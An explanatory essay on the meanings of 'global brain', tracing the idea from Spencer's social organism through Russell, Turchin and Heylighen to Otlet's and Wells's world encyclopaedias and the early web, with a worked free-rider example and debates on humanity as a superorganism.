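# The global brain: what the term has meant, and why its meanings matter for comparing routes to the singularity

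## What "global brain" names, and five questions that separate its meanings

"Global brain" means a planet-scale intelligence that arises from many connected parts, usually people and the computers and communication links they use. The phrase dates from the early 1980s, but related ideas are much older. Writers on sociology, theology, library science, the internet and artificial intelligence (AI) have used it, or a near-synonym, for different things. Some of these exist today, and others are forecasts or hopes.

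Two definitions of the global brain differ on what it is and whether anyone can control it. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen has written more on the subject than almost anyone. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011), he describes a collectively intelligent network of people, computers, knowledge bases and links, and adds, "No individual, organization or machine is in control of this system." The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), starts from an AI system that far outdoes people in some or all respects, and allows that an organisation may control it. She imagines the services of Alphabet, Google's parent company, growing together into an "Alphabet Global Brain". If Alphabet kept control of that system, it would be a global brain by Schneider's definition but not by Heylighen's.

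### The basic notions

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems. In a pub quiz team, one member may know football and another opera, so together they can answer more questions than either could alone. A team can also do worse than its best member, as when a loud player talks the others out of a correct answer. Heylighen's *The Global Brain FAQ* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2000) attributes a group's advantage over individuals to diversity, because a group whose members all made the same choices would be no smarter than a single person.

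Distributed intelligence is the ability to solve problems that lies in the interactions of many people or machines and not in any single one of them. For example, an online bookshop lists what other buyers of a book also bought. No customer set out to compile the list, and nobody at the shop needs to have read the books, because the recommendations come from thousands of separate purchases and a program that compares them. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, treats "collective or distributed intelligence" as one thing, and the two often coincide. But if a quiz team wins because one member knows all the answers, its intelligence is collective without being distributed, since the team solved the problems using only one person's knowledge.

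A superorganism, such as a beehive, is an organism whose parts are themselves organisms. Heylighen applies the idea to human society, which takes in ores, water and oil, turns them into goods, moves the goods to where people need them and excretes waste. In this picture, the global brain is the superorganism's nervous system, and people with their tools, buildings and cars make up its body. The global brain is therefore part of the superorganism, although authors sometimes use one term for the other.

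A whole shows emergence when it behaves in ways that are unexpected given the rules its parts follow. For example, drivers on a busy motorway keep their distance and brake when the car ahead brakes, yet a jam can form without an accident and creep backwards while the cars in it move forwards. Schneider takes her notion of emergence from the philosopher David Chalmers. She distinguishes weak emergence, in which the behaviour of the whole is surprising, from strong emergence, in which nobody could deduce it from the parts even in principle. Her global brain needs only weak emergence, which economies and ecosystems also display and which involves no new kind of force or substance.

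A complex adaptive system is a system of many interacting parts that learn and adjust. The standard example is an economy. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, some drinkers switch to tea, importers look for other suppliers and farmers elsewhere plant more bushes, all without a common plan. A heap of sand doesn't qualify, because its grains interact but don't learn. A complex adaptive system must be at least partly decentralised, though on Schneider's account it may contain hubs that gather and route much of the information.

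The remaining terms come from debates about AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a human across most kinds of thinking. It would have the breadth of an office worker who can draft a letter, plan a journey and learn a new card game. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. It would outperform people in medicine, diplomacy and mathematics about as much as the best chess programs outperform grandmasters at chess.

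The singularity is a supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world too fast and too far for us to foresee. The word comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a function becomes infinite. For example, 1 divided by 0.1 is 10 and 1 divided by 0.001 is 1,000; the result keeps growing as the divisor gets closer to 0, and dividing by 0 itself gives no answer. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word to human history and suggested that an AI able to create a still more intelligent one could trigger the singularity.

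In 2000, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen found Vinge's trigger "not unlike" a global brain that becomes intelligent enough to improve its own thinking. By 2026 he was treating the two as competing possibilities. He argues that an AI that works only on itself gains no new knowledge of the outside world, so its self-improvement should bring diminishing returns. He thinks the growth of distributed intelligence among people and machines is more likely.

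### Where the phrase comes from

Peter Russell, a British writer who had studied physics, psychology and computer science, introduced the phrase. In *Preface from 3rd Edition of The Global Brain*, written in 2007, he recalls sending commands from one computer to another over a cable at Cambridge in 1970. Five years later he read an article by the chemist James Lovelock about the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that the biosphere might work as a single self-regulating system. Russell wondered what humanity, a late arrival, contributed to such a system. Humans stand out from other species in how well they communicate and process information, so he came to see humanity as a planetary nervous system.

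Routledge and Kegan Paul published his book in Britain as *The Awakening Earth* (1982). The American publisher, Tarcher, called it *The Global Brain* because it had tested that title on the market and thought it would sell much better. *Mind of the Earth with Peter Russell*, New Dimensions' page for an audio programme, dates the American edition to 1983.

The two editions probably explain why sources disagree about when Russell coined the term. Heylighen's FAQ gives 1983 as the year Russell first used it, while Heylighen's 2011 review and *Peter Russell*, the biography on Russell's website, give 1982. The earlier date looks better, because Heylighen cites the 1982 book with the subtitle "The Global Brain", and the Wellcome Collection's record of the 1984 British printing has the same wording.

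Russell was already using the phrase for two things, only one of which existed. In a 2007 preface, he wrote that the global brain he had predicted was now a reality, meaning the networks that had spread since the first edition. But the central theme of his book was a collective awakening of humanity, which he could still only hope for.

Other names add to the confusion. In the FAQ, Heylighen lists planetary brain, world brain, global mind, noosphere, social brain and super-brain as "roughly equivalent synonyms". For the superorganism he adds Metaman, cybion, super-being and social organism, several of which were coined by single authors. The names are useful search terms, but they are only very roughly equivalent. "World brain" comes from the novelist H. G. Wells, who wanted a permanent world encyclopaedia open to everyone. The priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin used "noosphere"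 to mean the layer of thought and communication that humanity forms around the Earth.

*Differentiating the Concepts of Technosphere, Noosphere, and Global Brain* (Turner, 2021) distinguishes these terms from an ecological perspective. Turner explains that the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky saw the noosphere as physical, a biosphere that humanity has rebuilt in its own interests. Most versions of the noosphere would include the biosphere itself, with its forests and microbes, along with libraries and cables. The global brain does not include the biosphere, and Turner considers its lack of connection between human activity and the rest of the Earth system a weakness of the concept.

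Specialists waver on the same point. In a commentary on Teilhard, Vidal (2021) calls the global brain "almost synonymous" with the noosphere. In another 2021 paper, Vidal complains that "noosphere" is itself often defined unclearly, and separates two meanings: the planetary superorganism, and the sum of the information that humans and machines process. Equating the global brain with the noosphere therefore does little to clarify the term.

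### Heylighen's classification by metaphor

Heylighen's 2011 review, the best-known attempt to organize this literature, groups authors by their guiding metaphor or source of inspiration. Organicists see society as a living body, with industries as its digestive system and roads as its arteries. Herbert Spencer, one of the founders of sociology, is the main nineteenth-century organicist. Encyclopedists, such as Wells and the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet, picture a universal store of knowledge. Emergentists, including Teilhard and Russell, expect a new and higher level of consciousness.

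Heylighen criticises all three. He argues that organicists neglect conflict and competition, and that they tend to favour the status quo because they study society as it is. He thinks encyclopedists trust too much in rational planning and underestimate how hard it is to unify knowledge that keeps changing and depends on context. He considers emergentists prone to wishful thinking because they assume that more communication or awareness will produce a global brain, but do not explain how.

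Heylighen's own remedy is evolutionary cybernetics, which combines cybernetics, the study of communication and control in complex systems, with the Darwinian logic of variation and selection. Its central concept is the metasystem transition, the computer scientist Valentin Turchin's term for the step by which separate systems become parts of a new system that controls them. Single cells took this step when they formed multicellular organisms.

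Such steps are rare because any cooperative group attracts free riders, members who take the benefits and contribute nothing. Heylighen and the social scientist Donald T. Campbell proposed that shared culture can hold free riders in check. People who communicate closely tend to adopt the majority's views, so a free rider, who is typically a minority of one, comes under strong pressure to conform. Groups whose rules favour cooperation then outcompete the others, and they can grow as communication spreads. Heylighen called this solution preliminary, but the mechanism is specific enough to test or dispute, unlike the metaphors.

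The classification works well as a history of ideas, but it is less useful for identifying what a given author is talking about, because a metaphor describes what a thing resembles and leaves open what it consists of. Heylighen puts both Spencer's society and the Gaia hypothesis under organicism, although Spencer's society is made up of people and Gaia includes the atmosphere. A metaphor also leaves open whether the thing exists. Encyclopedism covers both Wells's world encyclopaedia, which was a proposal, and Wikipedia, which exists. The classification also does not separate the two definitions at the start of this section, since one can call a network a brain whether or not a company runs it. Heylighen himself asks for concrete mechanisms and models that go "beyond metaphor".

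### Five questions

Five plain questions, which come from none of these authors as a set, sort the senses of "global brain" by what their authors claim:

1. What are the parts?
2. Where does the intelligence lie?
3. Who controls it?
4. Is it conscious?
5. Does it exist yet?

Even a single author can vary what counts as part of the global brain. In the FAQ, Heylighen uses the term in a narrow sense, for a web that people use and algorithms have made more intelligent, and in a wider sense, for the whole global community of people interacting through the internet. He also sometimes treats the global brain as an ability rather than a network. *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society* (Heylighen and Lenartowicz, 2017) defines it as the distributed intelligence that emerges from people and technological agents on the internet.

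Listing the parts of a global brain does not show where its intelligence is. Even if an encyclopaedia held everything known about bridges, it would still take an engineer to build one. This is why Heylighen regards Wikipedia as close to the world memory that Otlet and Wells wanted but still far from an active global brain.

Control is a matter of degree. In the FAQ, Heylighen denies that any person, organisation or computer controls the global brain, and later he writes that all the people in it do. He compares it to a market, where customers' combined demands steer supply but no single customer does. But he also expects that a regulating body will sometimes have to change the network's standards or algorithms, which would give that body some control. Heylighen does not think a brain needs a central controller, because in his view human brains have none, only neurons whose parallel processes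 support one another or compete.

Whether a global brain counts as conscious depends largely on what an author means by the word. Heylighen distinguishes awareness of events from self-awareness, the capacity of a system to reflect on its own functioning. In 2000 he thought the global community was slowly becoming aware of itself, but that the web's algorithms had no such capacity. Neither claim establishes that the network has subjective experiences.

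Whether the global brain exists yet depends on the answers to the earlier questions. If networked people and computers are enough, it exists, as Russell said in 2007. If it must also think better than its members, someone has to show that it does. In 2026, Heylighen was still writing about a transition towards a global brain.

An ant colony is a simple test case. Its parts are the ants and perhaps the scent trails they lay. Its intelligence lies in their interactions. An ant that finds food marks the way home, others follow and strengthen the mark, and trails that no longer lead to food fade. Heylighen uses the term stigmergy for this kind of coordination, in which traces that individuals leave in a shared medium prompt further action. He points out in the FAQ that if no ant ever strayed from the existing trails, the colony would starve once the food at the end of them ran out.

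No ant controls the colony, not even the queen, who lays eggs but gives no orders. Someone outside the colony can still control it. In a laboratory tank, the ants form their own trails, but a keeper sets the temperature, decides where the food goes and can end the experiment at any time. A system with distributed intelligence can therefore have an owner. Heylighen and Schneider could agree about where the intelligence of a global brain lies and still disagree about who may control it.

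Whether the colony is conscious remains open. The trail mechanism explains its foraging without colony-level awareness, but that does not prove there is none. In the FAQ, Heylighen defines feelings more loosely, as a goal-seeking system's reactions to whatever helps or hinders it. By that standard, a colony that swarms out against an intruder has feelings, though few people would conclude that the colony, as distinct from its ants, can suffer. The question of existence requires no forecast, because ant colonies already exist.

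## Humanity as a single organism with a nervous system

The oldest sense of "global brain" is the organicist one, which treats humanity as a living body and the communications network as its nervous system. Writers in this tradition make a modest claim, that a society resembles an organism in some useful respects, and an ambitious one, that humanity is becoming an organism in its own right, an individual made of individuals, as an ant colony arguably is. The ambitious claim needs much more support, and evidence for the modest claim is often mistaken for evidence for the ambitious one.

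### Spencer's social organism and its exception

Herbert Spencer made the fullest nineteenth-century case that society is an organism in *The Principles of Sociology*, published from 1876 onwards. He observed that as societies grow, their parts become less alike. Everybody in a small band hunts, fights and builds huts, but in a large nation some people mine iron and others work it, and the ironworkers stop when the miners send them nothing. Spencer thought that this mutual dependence makes both an animal and a society a living whole. Crystals grow too, but one part of a crystal can change without much effect on the rest.

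He also compared lifespans. A firm can keep its name and its place in the market long after its first employees have died, much as an animal outlives most of its cells. Parts can also outlive the whole. A nation's farmers can carry on after invaders end its government and commerce, just as muscle fibres can still contract for a time after an animal dies.

Unlike an animal's cells, people mostly don't touch one another. Spencer replied to this objection that the parts of a body have to pass impulses to one another, and that people do this through language. His analogy therefore gave communication the role of the nervous system a century before the internet.

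But Spencer did not think that society had a brain. In the higher animals, some cells specialise in feeling and the rest feel nothing. In a society, consciousness stays spread among the members. No class of people can take over all the feeling, because people move about and change their work, and even the most mechanical jobs need feeling to be done properly. Spencer concluded that society "exists for the benefit of its members" and that its welfare, apart from theirs, is not worth pursuing, since it has no separate organ of feeling.

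The historian of science James Elwick connects this picture with the zoology of the 1840s and 1850s. Spencer had learned about invertebrates that many naturalists saw as compound animals, whose parts often had simple brains of their own. Spencer's model for society was closer to such a colony of semi-independent parts than to a human body controlled by its head.

Heylighen suggests that Spencer found nothing brain-like in society because he had no concept of a global information network. The internet weakens the part of Spencer's exception that concerns thought. Much of society's remembering, sorting and calculating now happens in data centres, so if that work counts as thought, thought has become more concentrated than he expected. The part that concerns feeling still stands, because people who go online can still feel pain and pleasure, and the traffic of messages is no evidence that the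 network can. If some part of society did come to feel on behalf of the whole, its welfare would matter too, but the welfare of the members would matter no less as long as they could still feel.

### Metaman, the cybiont and Miller's checklist

Spencer's twentieth-century successors kept the analogy and included machines in the organism. As Heylighen recounts, the French systems scientist Joël de Rosnay traced the flows of matter, energy and information through the world economy. He called his method the "macroscope" because it was meant to do for large wholes what the microscope does for small parts. He expected people and their technology to form a planetary being, which he later called the "cybiont", for cybernetic organism. The biologist Gregory Stock called his version Metaman in a 1993 book of that title, and compared the spread of railways and communication lines with the growth of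 arteries and nerves.

James Grier Miller made the comparison more systematic with his living systems theory, published in 1978. He analysed the abstract functions that any living system must perform, whether it is a cell or a nation: processing resources and information, protecting itself, learning and making decisions. Russell applied this theory to humanity in *The Awakening Earth* and claimed that society shows 18 of the 19 marks of a living system.

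The value of that score as evidence depends on what else would score well. A cruise ship with its crew takes in food and fuel, moves them through corridors and pipes, and discharges waste. Its hull keeps the sea out, its radar senses its surroundings, its log serves as a memory, and its officers make decisions on the bridge. It would pass most of the test, yet hardly anyone would call it an organism. Miller could have accepted the ship as a living system, because his theory covers social systems as well as biological ones. But "living system" is a wider term than "organism", so Russell's score supports only the weaker claim that humanity is a living system in Miller's sense.

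Counting matches also gives every function the same weight. Reproduction counts as just one, although natural selection could not have built complex organisms without it. A global society has no offspring, though Stock thought that Metaman might one day reproduce by spreading into space. The functions are also so abstract that an analyst can nearly always find something in society to match them. If parliament is not a convincing example of society's decision-maker, the analyst can propose the stock market instead. The checklist is more useful as a source of questions, such as how quickly society notices a new disease compared with how quickly a body does.

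### Gaia and Howard Bloom's older brain

The human superorganism is different from Gaia, Lovelock's self-regulating planet, though the two are easily confused. Gaia would have regulated its temperature and atmospheric composition long before there were people. Heylighen's FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web puts Gaia's intelligence at perhaps the level of a bacterium and describes Gaia and the human superorganism as still largely independent.

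Humanity and Gaia may even be at odds. Several writers in Heylighen's review compare humanity to a parasite or a tumour that consumes the Earth's resources. More hopeful writers expect humanity to become the Earth's partner and eventually an organ that helps the planet make decisions. Robert Muller, a former assistant secretary-general of the United Nations, thought that the UN and its associated organisations already formed part of the Earth's brain. If the hopeful writers are right, humanity's global brain will one day be Gaia's as well.

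The boundary between society and the biosphere is blurred. Spencer pointed out that one could count cattle and crops as parts of the social organism, since people breed them and could not live without them. His argument didn't depend on this, but anyone who accepts it counts a large part of the biosphere as part of society.

In *Global Brain* (2000), Howard Bloom uses the term for a mass mind that began with bacteria. This mind doesn't need computers and existed for billions of years before them. Stock and de Rosnay's usage leaves open when the global brain will arrive, whereas in Bloom's it already exists.

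### Turchin's metasystem transition

The analogies describe a finished organism. Turchin wanted his concept of the metasystem transition to explain how separate organisms could turn into one.

The process starts with a system that can survive by itself, such as a single cell. According to Principia Cybernetica Web (2000), the system then multiplies, and control over the copies develops. Systems of different kinds can also join, as in symbiosis. Control may be very crude at first. In the first many-celled organisms, according to the site, it only held the cells together. Later the cells specialise and form tissues and organs, and hormones and nerves come to regulate the whole. The controlling part often consists of modified copies of the original unit. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Integration and differentiation* gives the example of nerve cells, which are basically cells like any others.

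The new whole can become the starting point of another transition. In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin used the same scheme to describe the evolution of nervous systems. At each stage an animal has a "highest controlling device", the newest and most organised of its subsystems, and the next stage begins when something comes to control that device. Control of position is movement, and control of movement is irritability, the ability to react to a stimulus. Control of irritability is the reflex, control of reflexes is learning by association, control of association is human thought, and control of human thought is culture.

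Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn regarded the integration of people into societies as a metasystem transition that is still going on. Like Spencer, they compared language with a nervous system, but on Principia Cybernetica Web they added that people use it to model reality as well as to communicate. A language, with everything people have recorded in it, preserves what earlier generations found out, and everybody can improve it.

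Turchin expected the integration to become physical. He and Joslyn foresaw "human super-beings", in which people would communicate through "the direct connection of their nervous systems". He did not doubt that such connections would become possible, but he thought nobody could yet tell how far the integration would go. Spencer's exception rests on the lack of a physical bond between people, which linked nervous systems would supply. Even then, feeling need not leave the members and become concentrated elsewhere, since two linked people might both feel a pain that only one of them had felt before.

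The concept of a metasystem transition describes what changes better than it explains why the parts cooperate. Cells gain nothing by sticking together if some of them live off the others. Principia Cybernetica Web acknowledges that either form of the transition succeeds only if cooperation between the components is stable under evolution. Such cooperation is hard to achieve among people.

### The free-rider problem in numbers

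Suppose ten people have 10 units each, perhaps of money or labour. Whatever they put into a common pot triples, and all ten share the result equally, whether or not they contributed. If everyone gives everything, the pot grows from 100 to 300 and each person gets 30. If one person gives nothing, the pot grows from 90 to 270 and each person gets 27. The defector also keeps the original 10 and so ends up with 37, while each contributor has 27.

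Nor is this an accident of everyone else's generosity. A person who puts in one unit gets back three tenths of a unit, so giving 10 units always costs the giver 7:

| Number of others who give | Result if you give | Result if you keep |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 37 |
| 5 | 18 | 25 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 |

If all ten see this and act on it, each ends up with 10 units, a third of what they could have had. Each defector gains 7 units but reduces the group's total by 20.

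The problem gets worse as the group grows. If contributions to the pot are multiplied by *m* and shared equally among *n* people, each unit returns *m*/*n* to the giver, who gains only when *m* is greater than *n*. With a multiplier of 3, the return is 0.3 for ten people and less than a billionth for eight billion. Free riders are also harder to spot in a group that large.

Bodies have ways round this problem that societies lack. Most animals grow from a single fertilised cell, so their cells carry nearly the same genes, and a muscle cell can pass its genes on only by helping the reproductive cells do so. People differ in their genes, have children of their own and can often do well at their neighbours' expense. Heylighen concludes that humanity is not yet a superorganism and still faces basic obstacles to becoming one.

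### Three ways to keep people cooperating

Heylighen and Campbell's answer is the conformist pressure described in the previous section. In the example, keeping the money is a bad choice for anyone who minds the group's disapproval more than losing 7 units. But conformist pressure can equally sustain a bad rule. If nine people keep their money, the tenth is under pressure to keep theirs too. Heylighen and Campbell therefore also need competition between groups, in which a group whose members have 30 units each should beat one whose members have 10. This could explain how tribes and nations came to cooperate. It explains much less about humanity as a whole, which has no rival group to outcompete and whose members are mostly strangers who will never learn of one another's disapproval.

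The Australian evolutionist John Stewart relies on self-interest. In Heylighen's summary, a warlord who seizes a community to exploit it must make it thrive, or a rival will push him aside. So he protects it from attack and suppresses free riders. If he takes a tenth of whatever comes out of the pot, he gets 30 units when everyone contributes and nothing when nobody does, so he has a good reason to punish defectors. His subjects keep 27 each, compared with 10 if nobody contributed. But he could take 190 and leave them 11 each, which is still more than 10. Fear of rivals may hold him back. A world government would have no rivals, so it might suppress free riding very effectively and keep most of the gains for itself.

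The American writer Robert Wright argues that institutions such as writing, money and law turned zero-sum competition, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, into positive-sum cooperation, in which both can gain. But the possibility of mutual gain is not enough. The pot is already positive-sum, since it can turn 100 units into 300, yet each person still does better by not contributing. An institution has to tie what people receive to what they do. For example, the ten could sign a contract under which the pot pays out only if all of them contribute and otherwise returns their money. Anyone who refuses to contribute then gets 10 instead of 30.

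Arrangements of this kind work worldwide when a defector loses the benefit. For example, a country that rejects the internet's technical standards mainly cuts itself off. They are much harder to set up when defectors can't be excluded, because a country that keeps burning coal still enjoys the cooler climate that other countries pay for. Wright's answer therefore applies more widely than the other two, but only to some kinds of cooperation.

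Heylighen adds that people can share knowledge without having less of it. Someone who uploads a program loses very little and may gain a reputation or useful corrections. Holding back therefore offers no advantage, which may be why cooperation online has spread so far. This reasoning doesn't apply to fish, water or the atmosphere, which people can deplete or degrade by using them.

Conformist pressure and Stewart's managers both depend on competition between groups. The FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web argues that this competition would also keep rival global brains from lasting. It expects the less successful bloc to open up to the more successful one, as it thinks the Cold War showed. Competition might unite humanity this way, but the competition would then end. The winning bloc's laws and habits could last a long time, since laws often outlive the circumstances that led to them. But if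 those laws and habits decayed, no rival would be left to replace the bloc.

### Is humanity becoming a new kind of individual?

Biologists have a stricter term, "evolutionary transition in individuality", for the kind of change Turchin described. Such a transition occurs when organisms that once lived independently become parts of a larger individual, as single cells did in the first animals. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a theme issue of a Royal Society journal on whether human societies are going through one.

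In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) makes the most direct case that they are, by looking for three changes that accompanied earlier transitions in biology. The first is growth in size. People once lived in bands of about 25 to 40 within larger tribes. The Mesopotamian city of Uruk had roughly 40,000 inhabitants at its peak, the first Persian empire had at least 17 million, and China passed a billion by 1982. The second is specialisation. The number of occupations rose from between two and four in the Stone Age to more than 60 in ancient Egypt and several hundred in the Roman Empire, and a current American list has 5,412. The third is inseparability, which means that individuals or small groups cannot leave and survive entirely by themselves. Carmel thinks inseparability has been nearly complete since the first cities, because no small group has had all the skills it would need.

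The figures show a huge increase in interdependence, but the method makes the trend look steadier than it was. Carmel follows only the largest society of each period and marks only new records, so his series can never go down, however many empires collapse in between. He is less concerned about the collapses because he takes them as a sign that the transition is at an embryonic stage. He estimates inseparability from specialisation, because there are no data on how often groups broke away in the distant past. The order of events also differs from biology. Cells and insects first divided the work of reproduction, so that some bred and others served, whereas human societies have developed thousands of trades without a breeding caste.

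Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, considers that difference decisive. Natural selection can shape societies as it shapes animals only if there is a population of societies that produce daughter societies, and the successful ones produce more of them. Societies occasionally split, but mostly they spread. The biologist Daniel McShea, on whom Nejad Kourki draws, compares this to a stand of aspen that takes over a hillside by growing faster than its neighbours. Such growth can make something large, but it is poor at building complex adaptations because there are few copies to vary and select from. The philosopher Kim Sterelny makes a similar point about groups that grow by attracting newcomers, noting that a large tree is not fitter simply because it has more cells.

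Nejad Kourki allows that human history may contain major transitions in a looser sense, but objects to treating societies as evolutionary individuals. A global society is the hardest case because it would be the only one of its kind and so could not form a population, whereas a few hundred nations at least form a tiny one.

A theory built on culture tries to get round the difficulty. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint, argue that culture is taking over from genes as the main way in which people inherit useful traits, and that it favours groups. They compare the speed of the two with a formula from animal breeding:

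ΔZ = *h*²*S* / *G*

ΔZ is the rate at which a trait changes, *h*² is the share of its variation that people inherit, *S* is the strength of selection and *G* is the time between generations. A genetic generation lasts decades, whereas someone can learn a skill and teach it within an hour. If *h*² and *S* were the same for genes and culture, but *G* were 20 years for genes and one year for a cultural practice, culture would change 20 times as fast. Groups then benefit most, because one member's invention can spread to everybody through teaching alone.

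In *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, the University of Maine's announcement of the published theory, Waring asks whether your genes or the country you live in matters more for how your life turns out. If the answer is increasingly the country, then the success of groups is coming to matter more relative to the success of individuals. Waring and Wood think the process would finish only in the far future, if at all, and warn against treating it as progress or as inevitable.

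Waring and Wood propose tracking the process by measuring how much of the variation in people's reproductive success lies between groups rather than within them. A value near 1 would mean that a person's reproductive success depends almost entirely on which group they belong to. The measure makes sense for countries, but it would be zero for a single world society, which has no other groups to differ from. So even if the theory is right, the superorganisms it predicts are rival societies, and it gives no reason to think a planetary one is the natural end point.

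Scholars who accept that humans are in such a transition disagree about how far it has gone. Some think it ended long ago, with language and institutions or even with the growth of the brain about two million years ago. Waring and Wood report a more common view, that it has begun but is incomplete. The biologist Stephen Stearns suspects that it has stalled because migration and trade blur the boundaries between groups. If he is right, the global connections that advocates of a planetary organism welcome prevent smaller superorganisms from forming. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* places the turning point at the beginning of grain farming, which it compares with the fungus farming of some ants and termites.

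Part of the disagreement comes from the word "transition". *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* separates changes in how living things store and pass on information from changes that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Writing and the internet clearly changed how humans store and pass on information. Carmel and Nejad Kourki disagree about whether they also create such a unit, and Nejad Kourki has the stronger argument so far, at least for humanity as a whole.

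Even if Carmel is right, that would not explain the brain, because an individual organism can lack one, as plants do. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) raises this point about people who work closely with AI, asking what further organisation a person and a machine would need to be one thinker if they formed one evolutionary individual. The same question applies to a superorganism of eight billion people.

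### Must people become mere cells?

Many readers dislike the idea of a social organism for political reasons. According to a Roman story, the consul Menenius Agrippa calmed the rebellious plebeians by telling them that if the hands revolted against the other organs, the whole body would die. Marxists have objected that such comparisons protect the ruling class, while free-market economists have objected that they reduce people to cells and help justify totalitarian states.

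Carmel gives the worry a testable form. If society is becoming an individual, it should gain more control over its members, win more of its disputes with them, and meet more of their basic needs, as a body does for its cells. He finds evidence that protection and control have both increased and suggests that they are parts of the same process. Nejad Kourki urges caution, because people who believe that complex societies must take away freedom may stop defending it. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow have argued that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, functioned with little rule from above.

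In the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen answers that a group's intelligence depends on its diversity. He contrasts the global brain with the Borg, the species in *Star Trek* whose members share one mind and have no will of their own. He cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, according to which a system needs a range of responses to match the range of problems it faces. He also cites a simulation by Norman Johnson in which groups found better solutions when their members approached a problem in more varied ways.

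Diversity alone does not make anyone free, though. The cells of a body are extremely diverse, yet a liver cell cannot choose what it does. The reply is stronger if people are also independent, meaning that they reach their own judgements before hearing everyone else's. If ten people guess how many beans are in a jar of 1,000, and five say 800 and five say 1,200, their average is exactly right, although each person is wrong by 200. If the first person says 800 and the other nine copy that guess, the average is no more accurate than the first person's guess.

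But independence is hard to reconcile with Heylighen and Campbell's conformist pressure, which works on people's beliefs as well as their conduct. A group that punishes people for keeping their money may also punish them for saying 1,200 when everyone else says 800. The FAQ's comparison to traffic rules suggests a solution. Because everyone drives on the same side of the road, they can all go where they like. A society could likewise require conformity to a few rules of conduct and leave opinions alone. Some societies manage this fairly well, but nothing in the mechanism of conformity restricts it to those rules.

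The FAQ also promises that a global brain would tolerate people who stay outside it, as long as they do no harm, and predicts that few would want to stay out because the benefits of joining would be so great. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a person who cannot get a job, a bank account or a doctor's appointment without the network is only formally free to leave.

Defending freedom because it makes the group clever has a deeper weakness. This defence protects people only while their independence is useful, so it gives no protection to those whose judgement adds little. Spencer's argument avoids this problem. He thinks people matter because they can be happy or miserable, so a society would exist for its members' benefit even if it could think perfectly well without them.

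## From a world encyclopaedia to a web that learns

A society can share a memory without being an organism, as the users of a public library do. Two senses of "global brain" start from such a memory: the older is a store of everything people know, and the newer is a network that keeps reorganising that store by learning from the people who use it.

### Otlet's and Wells's world memories

By the end of the nineteenth century, there was too much knowledge to publish in a single set of volumes. Heylighen recounts that Paul Otlet therefore designed a system of texts and images connected by links. In 1935 Otlet imagined machinery that would register from a distance everything in the universe, and everything people produced, as it came into being. The result would be "the moving image of the world, its memory, its true duplicate". Anyone could sit in an armchair, pick a subject and read the relevant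 passage, enlarged, on their own screen.

H. G. Wells thought more about institutions than about machines. In the lectures and essays of *World Brain* (1938), he complained that the people who drew up the Treaty of Versailles had known far too little about how societies work. He wanted a large permanent staff to keep an up-to-date index of human knowledge, with every university and research institute sending in its results. Ordinary readers would have a row of volumes at home or in a nearby library, containing an account of the universe, a general history of the world, and references to the original sources. Students anywhere would be able to study an exact copy of any book on microfilm. Wells compared the encyclopaedia to a cerebral cortex and the universities to the lesser nerve centres that supply it.

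He also expected it to bring peace by giving humanity a common understanding and so a common purpose. This was too hopeful, because two countries can agree on exactly how much water flows down a river and still go to war over who gets it.

Otlet's machinery would record things, whereas Wells's staff would select and summarise them. A recording device can store a statement without anyone judging whether it is true, but its users then have to search through everything stored. Wells's editors would spare readers that search, but readers would have to trust the editors.

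### Who decides what the encyclopaedia says?

In 1999, W. Boyd Rayward, a historian of information science, argued that Wells's plan belonged to a way of thinking that involved social control and even repression. Wells favoured a world government, wanted a scientific elite to direct education, and hoped that the encyclopaedia would create an intellectual authority "sufficient to control and direct collective life". Rayward also doubted Wells's view that experts can fit everything known into one order that holds for everybody.

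Wells did warn that the first promoters might come to treat the organisation as their property and "make a group or a gang of it", and he wanted a society of supporters to protect it from profiteers. But this only guards against bad editors, and good ones make mistakes too. In 1938 most geologists rejected continental drift, so an honest and competent staff would probably have told every school in the world that continents don't move. The few geologists who disagreed would have had to argue against the only encyclopaedia anyone consulted.

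Wikipedia, the nearest thing to a world memory that anyone has built, handles such cases differently. According to Heylighen, by 2010 it had more than 3 million articles in English and smaller versions in over 200 other languages. Under its neutrality rule, editors are supposed to represent the significant views on a subject fairly and in proportion. An article written under that rule in 1938 would have correctly reported that most geologists rejected continental drift and a few accepted it.

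The rule still requires judgement, since somebody has to decide which views are significant. On Wikipedia, volunteers debate this, and administrators can lock a page or block a user. Unlike in Wells's time, anyone can look up who changed an article and when, and can restore an earlier version. This makes errors easier to challenge, but a reader who never opens a page's history depends on its editors about as much as Wells's readers would have depended on his.

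### How a web could learn from its readers

An encyclopaedia, however complete, does nothing until someone consults it. In 1962 the novelist Arthur C. Clarke predicted a world library by 2000, but he reserved the name "World Brain" for a superintelligent computer that would absorb the library by 2100. Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen looked for a nearer step from library to brain, and thought they had found it in the World Wide Web.

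The web, which Tim Berners-Lee launched in 1991, lets the author of any page link it to any other page, on any computer. Nobody has to approve the page or the link, so the web grew quickly and became hard to search. One proposed remedy was Berners-Lee's "semantic web", in which authors would label their information using formal categories so that computers could answer questions such as "which birds cannot fly?" The approach resembled Otlet's indexing. Building the semantic web proved harder than its supporters had expected, mainly because people could not agree on the categories.

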